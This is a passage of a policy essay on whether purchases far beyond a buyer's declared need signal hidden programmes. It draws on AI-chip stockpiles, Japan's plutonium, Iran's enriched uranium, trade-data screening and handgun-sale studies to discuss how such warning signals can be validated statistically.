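It called this very unlikely, because AI companies gain so much from combining their chips. That argument is good if the companies meant to install the chips at once, but weaker if they were stockpiling, because stored chips don't yet provide that benefit. The companies may have been stockpiling, since they had reason to expect a ban, and the US government did halt the sales shortly afterwards.

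Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) from TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress. The export ban explains the shell companies. A rush to buy doesn't, because a company that is only racing a deadline can order under its own name. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, the concealment is weak evidence of what the goods were for.

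### Shortages and duplicate orders

In 2025 AI companies' demand for memory chips caused a shortage for other buyers. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* reports that suppliers of DRAM, the main memory in computers and phones, held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024 but only two to four weeks in October 2025. That month Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the manufacturer Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people briefed on the talks. Such an order has no set quantity, so nobody can calculate an excess ratio for it.

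Some people bought memory they had no use for. A seller in Beijing told Reuters that she had set aside 20,000 units to sell when prices rose, and shops in Tokyo limited how much each customer could buy. Speculators like her are fairly easy to recognise eventually because they sell, whereas a secret programme that needs its chips will keep them even when the price doubles.

Shortages also lead buyers to order more than they expect to receive. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips and thinks each supplier will deliver a third of what it asks for. It orders 10,000 from each of three suppliers and gets about 10,000 in all. Its excess ratio is 3 if measured by orders but 1 if measured by deliveries. If the shortage ends early, the company cancels two of the orders or ends up with 20,000 chips it doesn't want.

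Buyers sometimes place duplicate orders when parts are scarce, and suppliers can misread these orders as badly as inspectors can. Customers of the network-equipment maker Cisco did this during the telecoms boom of 2000. When demand collapsed the next year, Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. An analyst with only Cisco's order book would also have overestimated demand. Duplicate orders are usually for the same specification and placed at about the same time, and buyers cancel many of them when supply improves.

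### Plans that run ahead of demand

In October 2025 OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for its Stargate data centres. The project would need up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month by 2029. Reuters reports that the chairman of SK Hynix's parent told an industry forum this was about twice the world's current output of high-bandwidth memory. The quantity is far more than any company was using in 2025, but no more than OpenAI's own plan requires.

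An inspector can't know whether a buyer's plan for 2029 will come true but can check whether the buyer is acting on it. A company that expects to install a million chips has to sign power contracts, borrow money and put up buildings. Deliveries should roughly keep pace with construction, though they needn't match it every month. Megaspeed, for example, had reason to buy before a planned export rule took effect, even without halls ready for the chips.

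Buyers sometimes end up with excess capacity because the customers they expected don't come. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many of China's new AI data centres stood unused, and cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. The 80 percent figure is rough, but the fall in rents is good evidence of a glut, because owners cut prices when they can't find customers.

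A buyer who overestimated demand should be trying to rent out or sell the idle chips, and its metered electricity use should be low. Misjudged demand is a poor explanation if the buyer rejects good offers to rent the chips and its electricity use matches a full load.

Government buyers can also build up a surplus because money they don't spend by the end of the fiscal year usually expires. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week. A purchase made for this reason should fall in the last days of the budget year, when other departments are also spending heavily. The surplus rifles in Afghanistan had a different administrative cause, since the requirement changed after they had arrived.

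### Japan's plutonium

In all these cases an outsider has to discover the excess, but Japan publishes the size of its plutonium surplus every year. Nuclear reactors create plutonium in their fuel. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel, and it can then go into a bomb or into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) for power stations. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, puts the country's separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Japan held 9.9 tonnes at home. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing.

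Japan has also pledged to hold no plutonium "without specific purposes". The declared purpose is reactor fuel, but no Japanese reactor started using any of this plutonium in 2025, so the excess ratio for that year has no finite value. The stock was 45.7 tonnes at the end of 2018, according to The Japan Times (2019), and fell by 1.3 tonnes over the next seven years. At that rate the remainder would last about 240 years, longer than Iraq's hospitals would have taken to use up the country's growth media.

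The surplus exists because Japan expected to have far more reactors burning plutonium. It shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had restarted only 15 by 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Only a few of these have used mixed-oxide fuel. The experimental fast reactor Joyo, which also runs on plutonium, has been out of action since 2007. Its operator postponed the restart again in April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*.

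Japan's own large reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, is late too. It was due in 1997, and its owner has postponed it 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan*. This delay has kept the surplus down. Another 201 tonnes of plutonium remain in used fuel, and Rokkasho will add to the separated stock when it opens unless the reactors use plutonium just as fast.

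In its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Japan was stockpiling plutonium "far beyond civilian needs". It asked for more intensive inspections and a timetable for correcting the imbalance between supply and demand. It also pointed to Japanese politics. In November 2025 the prime minister would not confirm that Japan's three principles against having nuclear weapons would survive a policy review, and the next month an official in her office reportedly said that Japan should have such weapons.

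Kitano (2026), in *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*, replied for Japan that the plutonium was for fuel and research, that the stock had shrunk since 2018, and that China's paper contained "unsubstantiated claims and numerous errors". In June, Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, added that Rokkasho has the IAEA's only on-site laboratory. Both ambassadors noted that one state, which they did not name, had stopped reporting its own civilian plutonium in 2017. The Japanese report lists China's holdings as "Unreported".

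China is right about the quantity, and it took its figures from the Japanese government's previous report. Kitano's statement that Japan uses most of the stock as fuel is hard to reconcile with a year in which it used none. But China's evidence does not point to a hidden programme. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and it found no sign of undeclared material. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the 2025 material balance for the reprocessing plants left 3.2 kilograms unaccounted for out of about 3,800, or less than 0.1 percent.

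The amount of plutonium inside Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes in 2025 because French factories had turned 1.3 tonnes into fuel for two reactors at Takahama and shipped it to Japan. The amount in France fell by as much. If the reactors burn that fuel over the next few years, the increase will have been a step towards using the plutonium.

### Iran's 60 percent uranium

Uranium is harder to justify than plutonium when no reactor is waiting to use it. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025) cites agency figures showing that Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew from 182 to 275 kilograms over about three months in early 2025. The stock had reached 440.9 kilograms by 13 June, according to an IAEA document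 cited in Liechtenstein's *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (2025).

Iran and six world powers tried to define how much uranium Iran needed in an interim agreement, the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013). It called for a later settlement that would keep Iran's enrichment "consistent with practical needs" and limit its stocks, but it gave no number. It also expected Iran to acquire modern reactors, which would raise the need, and foreign suppliers to provide modern fuel, which would lower it. Both sides could agree to the phrase because each could calculate the need differently.

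The interim terms were more exact. Iran could keep half of its uranium enriched to 20 percent as working stock for a research reactor in Tehran, in the form of oxide, which centrifuges can't enrich. It had to dilute the rest to 5 percent or less. If the half it kept was the declared need, the excess ratio was 2, though that half seems more likely to have been negotiated than measured. The oxide requirement was better designed, since it let Iran hold fuel for the reactor in a form less convenient for a bomb.

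Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Officials said the uranium was for medical isotopes, and President Hassan Rouhani also called the enrichment a response to the sabotage. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Isotope producers have used highly enriched uranium, so the Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* slightly overstates the case when it says that uranium enriched this far has no peaceful purpose. But producers worldwide needed only tens of kilograms a year, so medical use can't account for Iran's 440 kilograms.

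### What an open stock gives its owner

A stock that inspectors have weighed does not show that its owner is hiding another, but it does shorten the time the owner would need to build a weapon. For Iran, most of that reduction comes from the stock's enrichment level.

In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, comes mixed with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 60 percent enrichment it comes with 0.67 kilograms, and at 90 percent with 0.11. Nearly all the unwanted material has already gone by 60 percent. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Using the standard formula, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves waste at 0.3 percent. If it starts from 60 percent and leaves waste at 20 percent, it takes about 2.2 units. For Iran's whole stock, that gives

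> 440.9 kg at 60 percent → about 250 kg at 90 percent, for some 560 units of work.

Hecker thought that the 2,000 centrifuges he saw at Yongbyon could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, which takes about 7,700 separative work units. A plant like that could finish enriching Iran's stock in roughly four weeks. Iran would still have to make the metal and build a working device. The IAEA's glossary lists 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock holds enough for about ten. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* gives the same number.

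Stockpiling plutonium saves less time. The same glossary gives one to three weeks for turning unused mixed oxide into metal bomb parts and one to three months for used reactor fuel, if the factories already exist. Having separated plutonium on hand would therefore save Japan perhaps two months compared with starting from used fuel.

1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* quotes the head of a Chinese arms-control association, who said in October 2026 that Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium could make several thousand warheads. Using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per warhead, it could make about 5,500. But more than three quarters of the plutonium is in Britain and France, which would be very unlikely to ship it to a country building a bomb. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about 1,200 warheads.

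Even the figure of 1,200 is weak evidence of what Japan wants. A government that wished only to keep the option of a small arsenal would need a few hundred kilograms, so most of the stock adds nothing to that option. A failed fuel programme and a deliberate reserve would both leave tonnes of plutonium in store. Japan's next steps would be better evidence. If Rokkasho opens and separates plutonium faster than reactors burn it, the government will have chosen to enlarge a surplus it has promised to reduce, and China's suspicion will deserve more weight. One official's remark is little reason for suspicion, especially since politicians in both the ruling and opposition parties criticised it.

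Iran's choice was more deliberate, because it kept enriching uranium to 60 percent when its stock was already far above any civilian need. That suggests it wanted the option of a bomb, but it may also have wanted something to trade. In 2013 it had agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for the suspension of sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and its car industry. A bargaining chip is most useful when the other side can see it, which fits with Iran letting inspectors keep measuring the uranium. An open reserve for a bomb would look the same, though, and Iran may well have wanted both.

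### When an open stock disappears from view

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Then Israel and the United States bombed the main sites, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to them. A second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November the agency still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

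The agency could no longer account for a surplus that Iran had held openly. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's version of the report, points out that the agency's inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran diverted it to weapons. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and inspectors would have lost track of it whether or not Iran had moved any.

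Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also ambiguous. According to The Times of Israel, Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement backing the demand for an end to attacks and threats. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no state may suspend its inspection agreement on its own. The Western states have the better legal case, but a state that feared inspections would help its attackers choose targets would keep inspectors out even if it had moved nothing.

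The enrichment plant Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025 is a more specific worry. The IAEA had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In June 2026 the agency's head said the widespread impression was that the highly enriched uranium remained near there.

Inspectors last measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, so that is the most Iran could have diverted from it. Iran could have more today, because any surviving centrifuges could have been enriching its lower-grade uranium since then. The IAEA (2025) had warned that the longer it could not check the stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them. Even if inspectors return and find all 440.9 kilograms, they will still have to establish whether Iran made more while they were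 away.

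## How can the warning signal be validated?

Iraq's imports of growth media led inspectors to a real weapons programme, but the CIA wrongly inferred another from its orders for aluminium tubes. An official can't tell from these two cases how far to trust the next surplus. Validating the signal requires showing that large surpluses are more common among buyers with a hidden programme than among buyers without one, and measuring how much more common they are.

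The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an alarm indicates a hidden programme. It is the detection rate (the share of hidden programmes that set off the alarm) divided by the false-alarm rate (the share of honest buyers that set it off). The probability that a flagged buyer has a hidden programme also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all buyers that have one.

### A thousand buyers

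Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 buyers, of whom 10 hide a programme. It raises an alarm whenever a buyer acquires more than three times its declared need. The alarm goes off for 80 percent of the hidden programmes and for 5 percent of the honest buyers:

> 10 × 80% = 8 true alarms
>
> 990 × 5% ≈ 50 false alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 buyers have hidden programmes, and the warning signal flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the 990 honest buyers. It would correctly flag 8 buyers and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 14 percent of its alarms would be right. Most alarms would be false because honest buyers outnumber the others 99 to 1.

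Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

> odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Before the alarm, the odds that a buyer has a hidden programme are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The alarm goes off for 80 percent of buyers with hidden programmes and 5 percent of honest buyers, a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Hidden programmes are therefore 16 times more common relative to honest buyers among those flagged. This raises the odds to 16 to 99, which is a probability of 16 ÷ 115, or about 14 percent.

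How often an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, the share of buyers who are hiding a programme. If one buyer in 10 hides a programme, an alarm is correct 64 percent of the time, but if one in 10,000 does, the same alarm is correct only 0.16 percent of the time. Two officials who agree on how good the alarm is can therefore disagree about whether to believe it, if they assume different base rates.

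When hidden programmes are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few programmes. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 100 percent would make an alarm right 17 percent of the time, while instead cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would make it right 45 percent of the time.

### Two indicators, or one counted twice

Suppose a second indicator also has a likelihood ratio of 16. Perhaps the buyer has given the seller a false address. If the two indicators are independent, the agency can multiply again:

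> 1 to 99 × 16 × 16 = 256 to 99, or 72 percent.

About 6.4 of the 8 hidden programmes and 2.5 of the 50 honest buyers also show the second indicator. An agency that acts only when it sees both indicators will raise fewer false alarms, but it will catch 64 percent of hidden programmes instead of 80 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if an honest buyer who shows one indicator is no more likely than other honest buyers to show the other, and the same holds among hidden programmes. This condition often fails when both indicators come from the same source. If a customs database counts a shipment twice, that single error gives the agency two warning signs, because the buyer seems both to have bought too much and to have goods missing.

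Suppose that, because of errors like this, half the honest buyers and 90 percent of the hidden programmes with the first indicator also have the second. The second indicator then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the probability of a hidden programme rises from 14 percent to 22 percent instead of 72 percent. If the second indicator only repeats the first, the probability stays at 14 percent.

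American intelligence had this problem before the Iraq war. The WMD Commission found that virtually all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories came from one informant, who had made them up. It also criticised the short reports the president received each morning. According to *Case Study*, a steady run of these reports on one subject seemed to confirm the story even when they all came from the same source.

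Banks that finance trade use several warning signs at once to screen for military and dual-use goods. ITFA (2025), a trade-finance industry body, recommends combining software with fixed rules and checking for other signs such as shell companies, complex shipping routes and transshipment. This is good advice if the signs are at least partly independent. But a legitimate distributor in a busy port may well use complex routes and tranship its goods, so a bank that multiplies the weights of these two signs as if they were independent will be far too suspicious of distributors.

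### The trouble with known cases

An agency can estimate the detection rate by applying the alarm to past cases where the truth is now known, but there are very few of these. If the alarm goes off for 8 of 10 known programmes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Testing a small group of honest buyers gives a similarly imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If none of 20 sets off the alarm, the rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The agency would need about 300 honest buyers without a single alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

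Historians know only about the hidden programmes that somebody caught, and studying more old cases would not fix this problem. Suppose 20 states ran hidden programmes, and 10 of them bought far more than they needed while the other 10 bought carefully. Investigators caught 9 of the extravagant buyers and 2 of the careful ones. A researcher who studied the 11 known cases would find a surplus in 9 of them and report a detection rate of 82 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent.

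This bias is worst when the surplus is what led investigators to the programme. Iraq's biological programme belongs in any list of known cases, but it isn't a fair test of the surplus indicator because inspectors uncovered it partly through that indicator. A fairer test would use programmes discovered in another way, such as through a defector, and check whether their old purchasing records show a surplus.

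The known innocent cases have a similar bias. Inspectors investigate buyers whose purchases look suspicious, so most of the buyers they have cleared looked suspicious to begin with. A researcher who used only these buyers as the honest group would greatly overestimate the false-alarm rate.

### Rating evidence under every explanation

Intelligence analysts seldom have enough cases for statistics, so they weigh explanations by judgement, using a method that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. A CIA primer on analytic technique includes it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence, then takes each item in turn and asks how well it fits each explanation. An item that fits them all equally well does not help to choose between them, however alarming it looks. The analyst gives most weight to evidence that fits poorly with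 one or more of the explanations.

Comparing how well the evidence fits each rival explanation applies the likelihood ratio without numbers. Analysts of Iraq's aluminium tubes asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but neglected whether they were a better fit for rockets. The WMD Commission also complained that some analysts had started to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. A list of rival explanations makes both mistakes easier to notice, because analysts have to record how well the evidence fits each one, including rockets.

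But the ratings are opinions, and analysts who agree may all have read the same reports. Five of them can call a surplus "much more likely" with a hidden programme without anyone having counted how often surpluses occur with and without one. The method also fails if analysts don't consider the true explanation. An analyst who considers only a hidden programme and a clerical error will overrate the evidence against a company that is stockpiling before an export ban. Rating the evidence helps analysts decide what to look for next, but it can validate an indicator only if they write down their probabilities and someone later checks them against what happened.

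### Test purchases and invented programmes

An agency can test the warning signal by creating cases in which it knows the truth. For example, it can send investigators to place suspicious orders and see whether the sellers report them. Researchers have used a similar approach to test whether gun dealers would take part in illegal purchases. *Crime Gun Risk Factors* (Koper, 2007) cites evidence from Sorensen and Vittes that half the dealers in large American cities may be willing to sell a handgun to someone who is buying it for another person.

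If sellers of AI chips reported 20 of 50 suspicious test orders, an official would know that the reporting system misses more than half of such orders. This matters because a suspicious order can't serve as a warning if nobody reports it. But test purchases only measure how sellers behave, so they can't show how often real buyers with large orders have a hidden programme.

Tests on simulated data have a different weakness, because the result depends on how the researcher thinks a hidden programme would buy. A researcher can add 20 invented programmes to real import records and count how many the software finds. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips for its declared business and 40,000 for a secret project. If it buys them all itself, its excess ratio is 5, which exceeds a threshold of 3. If it spreads the extra 40,000 over eight companies that each have a real need for 10,000, each has a ratio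 of 1.5 and none is flagged. The measured detection rate would be 100 percent if all 20 invented programmes bought the first way, and zero if they all bought through other companies.

Researchers often test software on something easier to find than wrongdoing. *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data* (2021) describes a test on US import records from 2015 to 2017 that counted rare combinations of entries as hits, including combinations absent from the training data. This is a reasonable test of whether software can find unusual shipments, but it doesn't show whether those shipments are illegal, since a company's first order from a new supplier is also unusual.

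*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025), a study of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, ran several such methods on 100,000 trade records. They flagged very large shipments, odd prices per kilogram and vague descriptions. As validation, the study cites a sharp rise in very large shipments in early 2021, which it links to a new American law, the AIM Act. The rise shows that the methods can detect large shipments. But a change in the law is one of the most common innocent reasons for a sudden change in buying, so the result could just as well be evidence that the methods raise false alarms.

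### Searching trade data for nuclear suppliers

The most relevant attempt to check such software against real cases concerns nuclear procurement. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports on a two-year project by C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. The researchers used shipping records that name the sender and receiver of each shipment. They found that screening by product code did little to reveal new suspects, because the codes are too broad to pick out nuclear-related goods.

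The researchers had more success by following trading partners. In Pakistan they started with 55 organisations that the American or Japanese government had identified as buying for the nuclear programme. They found the foreign companies that supplied them, then looked for those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 new "entities of concern". During the research, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List at least six companies that the project had rated particularly high-risk.

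Six out of 3,080 is about one in 500. The other 3,074 may not have been innocent, since the department lists only companies it knows about and decides to act against. To judge whether the method worked well, one would need to know how often the department lists Pakistani importers that don't share a supplier with a known nuclear buyer. It also matters whether officials had seen the researchers' findings, because a listing prompted by the research would not be independent confirmation of it.

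The project also trained software to recognise companies already on the government lists when shipping records misspelled their names. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments it flagged 46, and analysts took about an hour to decide that two were false positives. This low error rate applies only to matching companies already on a list, because the analysts did not check whether any new suspect had a hidden programme. Arterburn and colleagues say the model is poor at finding new companies.

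To find new suspects, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. They trained it on every shipment except those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme. When they ran it on all the records, it reconstructed ordinary shipments well and unfamiliar ones badly, so analysts examined the shipments with the largest errors. This produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the Commerce Department later listed at least four of the companies.

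One lead was a company about half an hour's drive from an enrichment plant. It did not appear online or in company registers, and it imported lathes, valves, heat exchangers and ball bearings. The earlier manual search had missed it because the company had never traded with a known nuclear buyer. During the project, the department took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers. This is probably the best result in the study, although action against a supplier is only indirect evidence about the customer.

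Four listings from 50 leads is 8 percent, which would be good for such a rare activity. But part of the result is hard to interpret because the training data excluded the known nuclear buyers' shipments. The software might have reconstructed them badly only because they were new to it. A fair test would also exclude a random group of ordinary companies from training. If their shipments produced equally large errors, the software would be detecting unfamiliar companies rather than nuclear procurement.

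The study's figures also don't give a detection rate, which would require knowing how many nuclear buyers the software missed. Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* reports that Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says the aim is to make it nearly impossible for a proliferator to escape detection. A list of successes can't show how close that aim is.

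Nelson, in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, trains software to separate shipments of strategic goods from ordinary trade. This could help customs officers choose what to open, but it would not separate an honest buyer of a controlled lathe from a dishonest one. Lee, Lim and Yim, in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, conclude that trade data can help predict the risk of nuclear proliferation. Neither study uses the excess ratio as its indicator, and shipping records alone would not be enough to calculate it, because they show what a company received but not how much it needed.

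### Handguns, where there are enough cases

Data on American handgun sales come much closer to a proper validation. Dealers must report a "multiple sale" to the federal firearms agency, ATF, when one person buys two or more handguns from the same dealer within five business days. Some of these buyers are supplying criminals. Maryland kept records of handgun sales, so Koper could follow 235,011 sales from the 1990s and see which guns police later recovered.

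Until October 1996, when Maryland limited most buyers to one handgun a month, the results were as follows:

| | Guns sold | Recovered by police | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sales | 40,274 | 1,421 | 3.5% |
| Other sales | 139,970 | 5,041 | 3.6% |

By March 2000, when the data end, police had not recovered 96.5 percent of the guns from multiple sales. These guns were no more likely to be recovered than guns bought singly. Multiple sales accounted for 22.0 percent of the recovered guns and 22.4 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so on these figures alone a multiple sale is useless as a warning sign.

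Koper then compared guns with similar buyers, dealers and features, and found that police were 16 percent more likely at any given time to recover a gun from a multiple sale than one from a single sale. This small effect had been hidden because older buyers and white buyers were more likely to buy several guns at once, but police were less likely to recover the guns they bought.

The effect was larger where guns crossed into a jurisdiction with stricter laws. Among guns bought by people in Washington's Maryland suburbs, those from multiple sales were 39 percent more likely to turn up in Washington. They were 64 percent more likely to turn up there in the hands of someone other than the buyer, which is better evidence of trafficking. This second estimate is based on 233 guns, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 118 percent. In Baltimore the overall increase was 9 percent, which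 could easily be due to chance.

Even the larger effects don't make the warning signal very informative. About 1.4 percent of the handguns sold in Washington's Maryland suburbs turned up in the city within five years. Raising that by 39 percent gives 1.9 percent, so about 98 of every 100 guns from multiple sales would not have turned up there in that time. According to Koper's summary, multiple sales accounted for roughly a quarter of recovered guns, but they also accounted for roughly a quarter of sales. He still thinks that requiring dealers to report multiple sales is prudent, which seems right because a report takes little effort and investigators can combine it with other evidence.

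These percentages are of guns, not sales. If every multiple sale was of exactly two guns and police never recovered both, about 7 percent of the sales led to a recovery. Recovery is also an imperfect measure of crime. Police do not trace every gun that criminals use, and some guns they trace had no part in a crime, as ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* points out.

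### Larger purchases and better models

Newer data from California suggest that a larger purchase is not always more suspicious. Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024) studied about 4.3 million handguns in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*. Police recovered 0.8 percent of these guns in connection with crimes. The study compared people who had bought other handguns in the previous year with people who had bought none, adjusting for age, criminal record and many other differences.

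| Handguns bought in the previous year | Risk of recovery, compared with none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.73 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.70 |
| More than 12 | 1.60 |

Buying several guns was associated with a lower risk, presumably because many of these buyers were collectors. The risk rose only for people who bought more than 12 a year, who are already unusual because California normally limits people to one firearm a month. For these buyers, the risk was more than twice as high for weapons offences, such as illegal possession, but only about a quarter as high for violent crimes. Police who arrest someone for illegal possession may seize their whole collection, which could explain part of the increase.

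An official who assumed that suspicion rises steadily with quantity would therefore have been wrong over most of the range. The same could be true of the excess ratio, though nobody has the data to check. A ratio of 2 might be mildly reassuring if it is typical of cautious companies with good credit, while a ratio of 20 might be a strong warning.

Laqueur, Smirniotis and McCort (2024), in *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, tried to do better by combining 81 facts about the buyer, gun, dealer and neighbourhood. They used 7.8 million California gun transactions. In 0.2 percent of these, police recovered the gun in a crime within a year. They built the model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest, so they could not choose a threshold that happened to suit the test cases.

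They also kept crime guns as rare in the test as they are in reality. Rarity strongly affects the share of alarms that are right. If the agency with 1,000 buyers tested its alarm on 500 hidden programmes and 500 honest buyers, 94 percent of the alarms would be right. In actual use, where hidden programmes are much rarer, 14 percent would be.

The model scores each sale between 0 and 1, and an official can choose the minimum score that sets off the alarm. The last column of this table follows from the published rates and the 0.2 percent base rate, except in the bottom row, where it is a direct count.

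| Score needed for an alarm | Crime guns caught | Other guns flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 45% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.98 | under 1% | 12 guns | 74% |

At the standard threshold of 0.50, the likelihood ratio is about 5, and 99 alarms in 100 are false. At 0.98, the model flagged only 47 sales in the test data, and police recovered 35 of those guns within a year. But the test data contained roughly 4,800 crime guns, so the model missed more than 99 percent of them. Laqueur and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and suggest mild uses, such as sending high-risk buyers a letter about the law during the waiting period.

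The number of guns a person had bought was one of the model's more useful predictors, though again the result was unexpected. Buyers whose guns police recovered within a year had made fewer purchases in the previous 20 years, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.6 for everyone else.

All these results depend partly on where the police look. Black buyers' guns were much more likely to turn up in the data, and Laqueur and colleagues can't tell how much of this is due to behaviour and how much to police surveillance. A chip-control agency could have the same problem. If it mainly inspects companies with Chinese owners, most of the smugglers it finds will be among them, and it may overestimate how well Chinese ownership predicts smuggling.

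### Why these rates don't apply to states

Koper's 16 percent, like any other figure from handgun sales, should not be applied to a state that buys too many chips, because a gun buyer does not declare a need. The threshold for a multiple sale, two handguns in a week, is arbitrary and unrelated to how many guns the buyer could use. In Iraq, inspectors could compare imports with the hospitals' consumption, and the surplus was enormous. An indicator like that may well be far stronger than a multiple sale.

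States also differ from gun buyers. Millions of people buy guns in separate transactions, so researchers can estimate an average with some precision. But the United Nations has fewer than 200 member states, a handful of suppliers serve most of them, and one export ban can change all their purchases at once. Unlike most straw purchasers, a state can also invent a declared need, set up front companies and wait ten years before it uses what it bought.

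Maryland's data suggest that a rate can become outdated even within the same state. After the 1996 law, the buyers still allowed multiple sales were mostly registered collectors. Police recovered 1.1 percent of their guns during the study, compared with 2.1 percent of those from single sales. Multiple sales had become a sign of lower risk because the law had changed who was buying. New export rules could similarly reverse an indicator for chips if they led smugglers to place smaller orders while honest companies kept placing large ones.

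### What a record for chip purchases would contain

For AI chips there is nothing like Maryland's sales register yet. The big disputed purchases are few, and no court or inspection has settled most of them. An agency such as BIS could start a useful record with the cases it already handles, provided it records them before it knows how they end. Each entry would need:

- the buyer's declared need, the method behind it and the date of any later revision
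- the chips delivered over the same period, by serial number, with orders in a separate column
- the threshold for an alarm, fixed in advance, and whether the buyer crossed it
- the other indicators, and the original source of each one
- the innocent explanations that officials considered, and what they expected to see if each was true
- the outcome, which could be a confirmed programme, confirmed diversion without one, a cleared buyer or an unresolved case.

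Checking whether a warning was right requires evidence other than the surplus itself. A full count of chips by serial number would be enough to check for diversion, and records of what the chips computed would be enough for a hidden programme. Being on the Entity List would not be enough evidence, because officials can list a company for the same purchases that triggered the warning. Unresolved cases should stay in the record, since leaving them out would make the signal seem more or less reliable than it is, depending on which cases are hardest to resolve.

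The agency would also have to inspect a random sample of buyers that the signal had not flagged. ATF did something similar with gun dealers in 1998. It checked a random sample and found guns missing from the stock of 8 percent of regular dealers and 27 percent of pawnbrokers, according to unpublished data that Koper cites. One percent of the regular dealers and 7 percent of the pawnbrokers were missing more than 25 guns. An investigator who finds 30 guns missing at a shop can use figures like these to judge how unusual that is, but nobody knows how unusual it is for a cloud company to be missing 300 chips.

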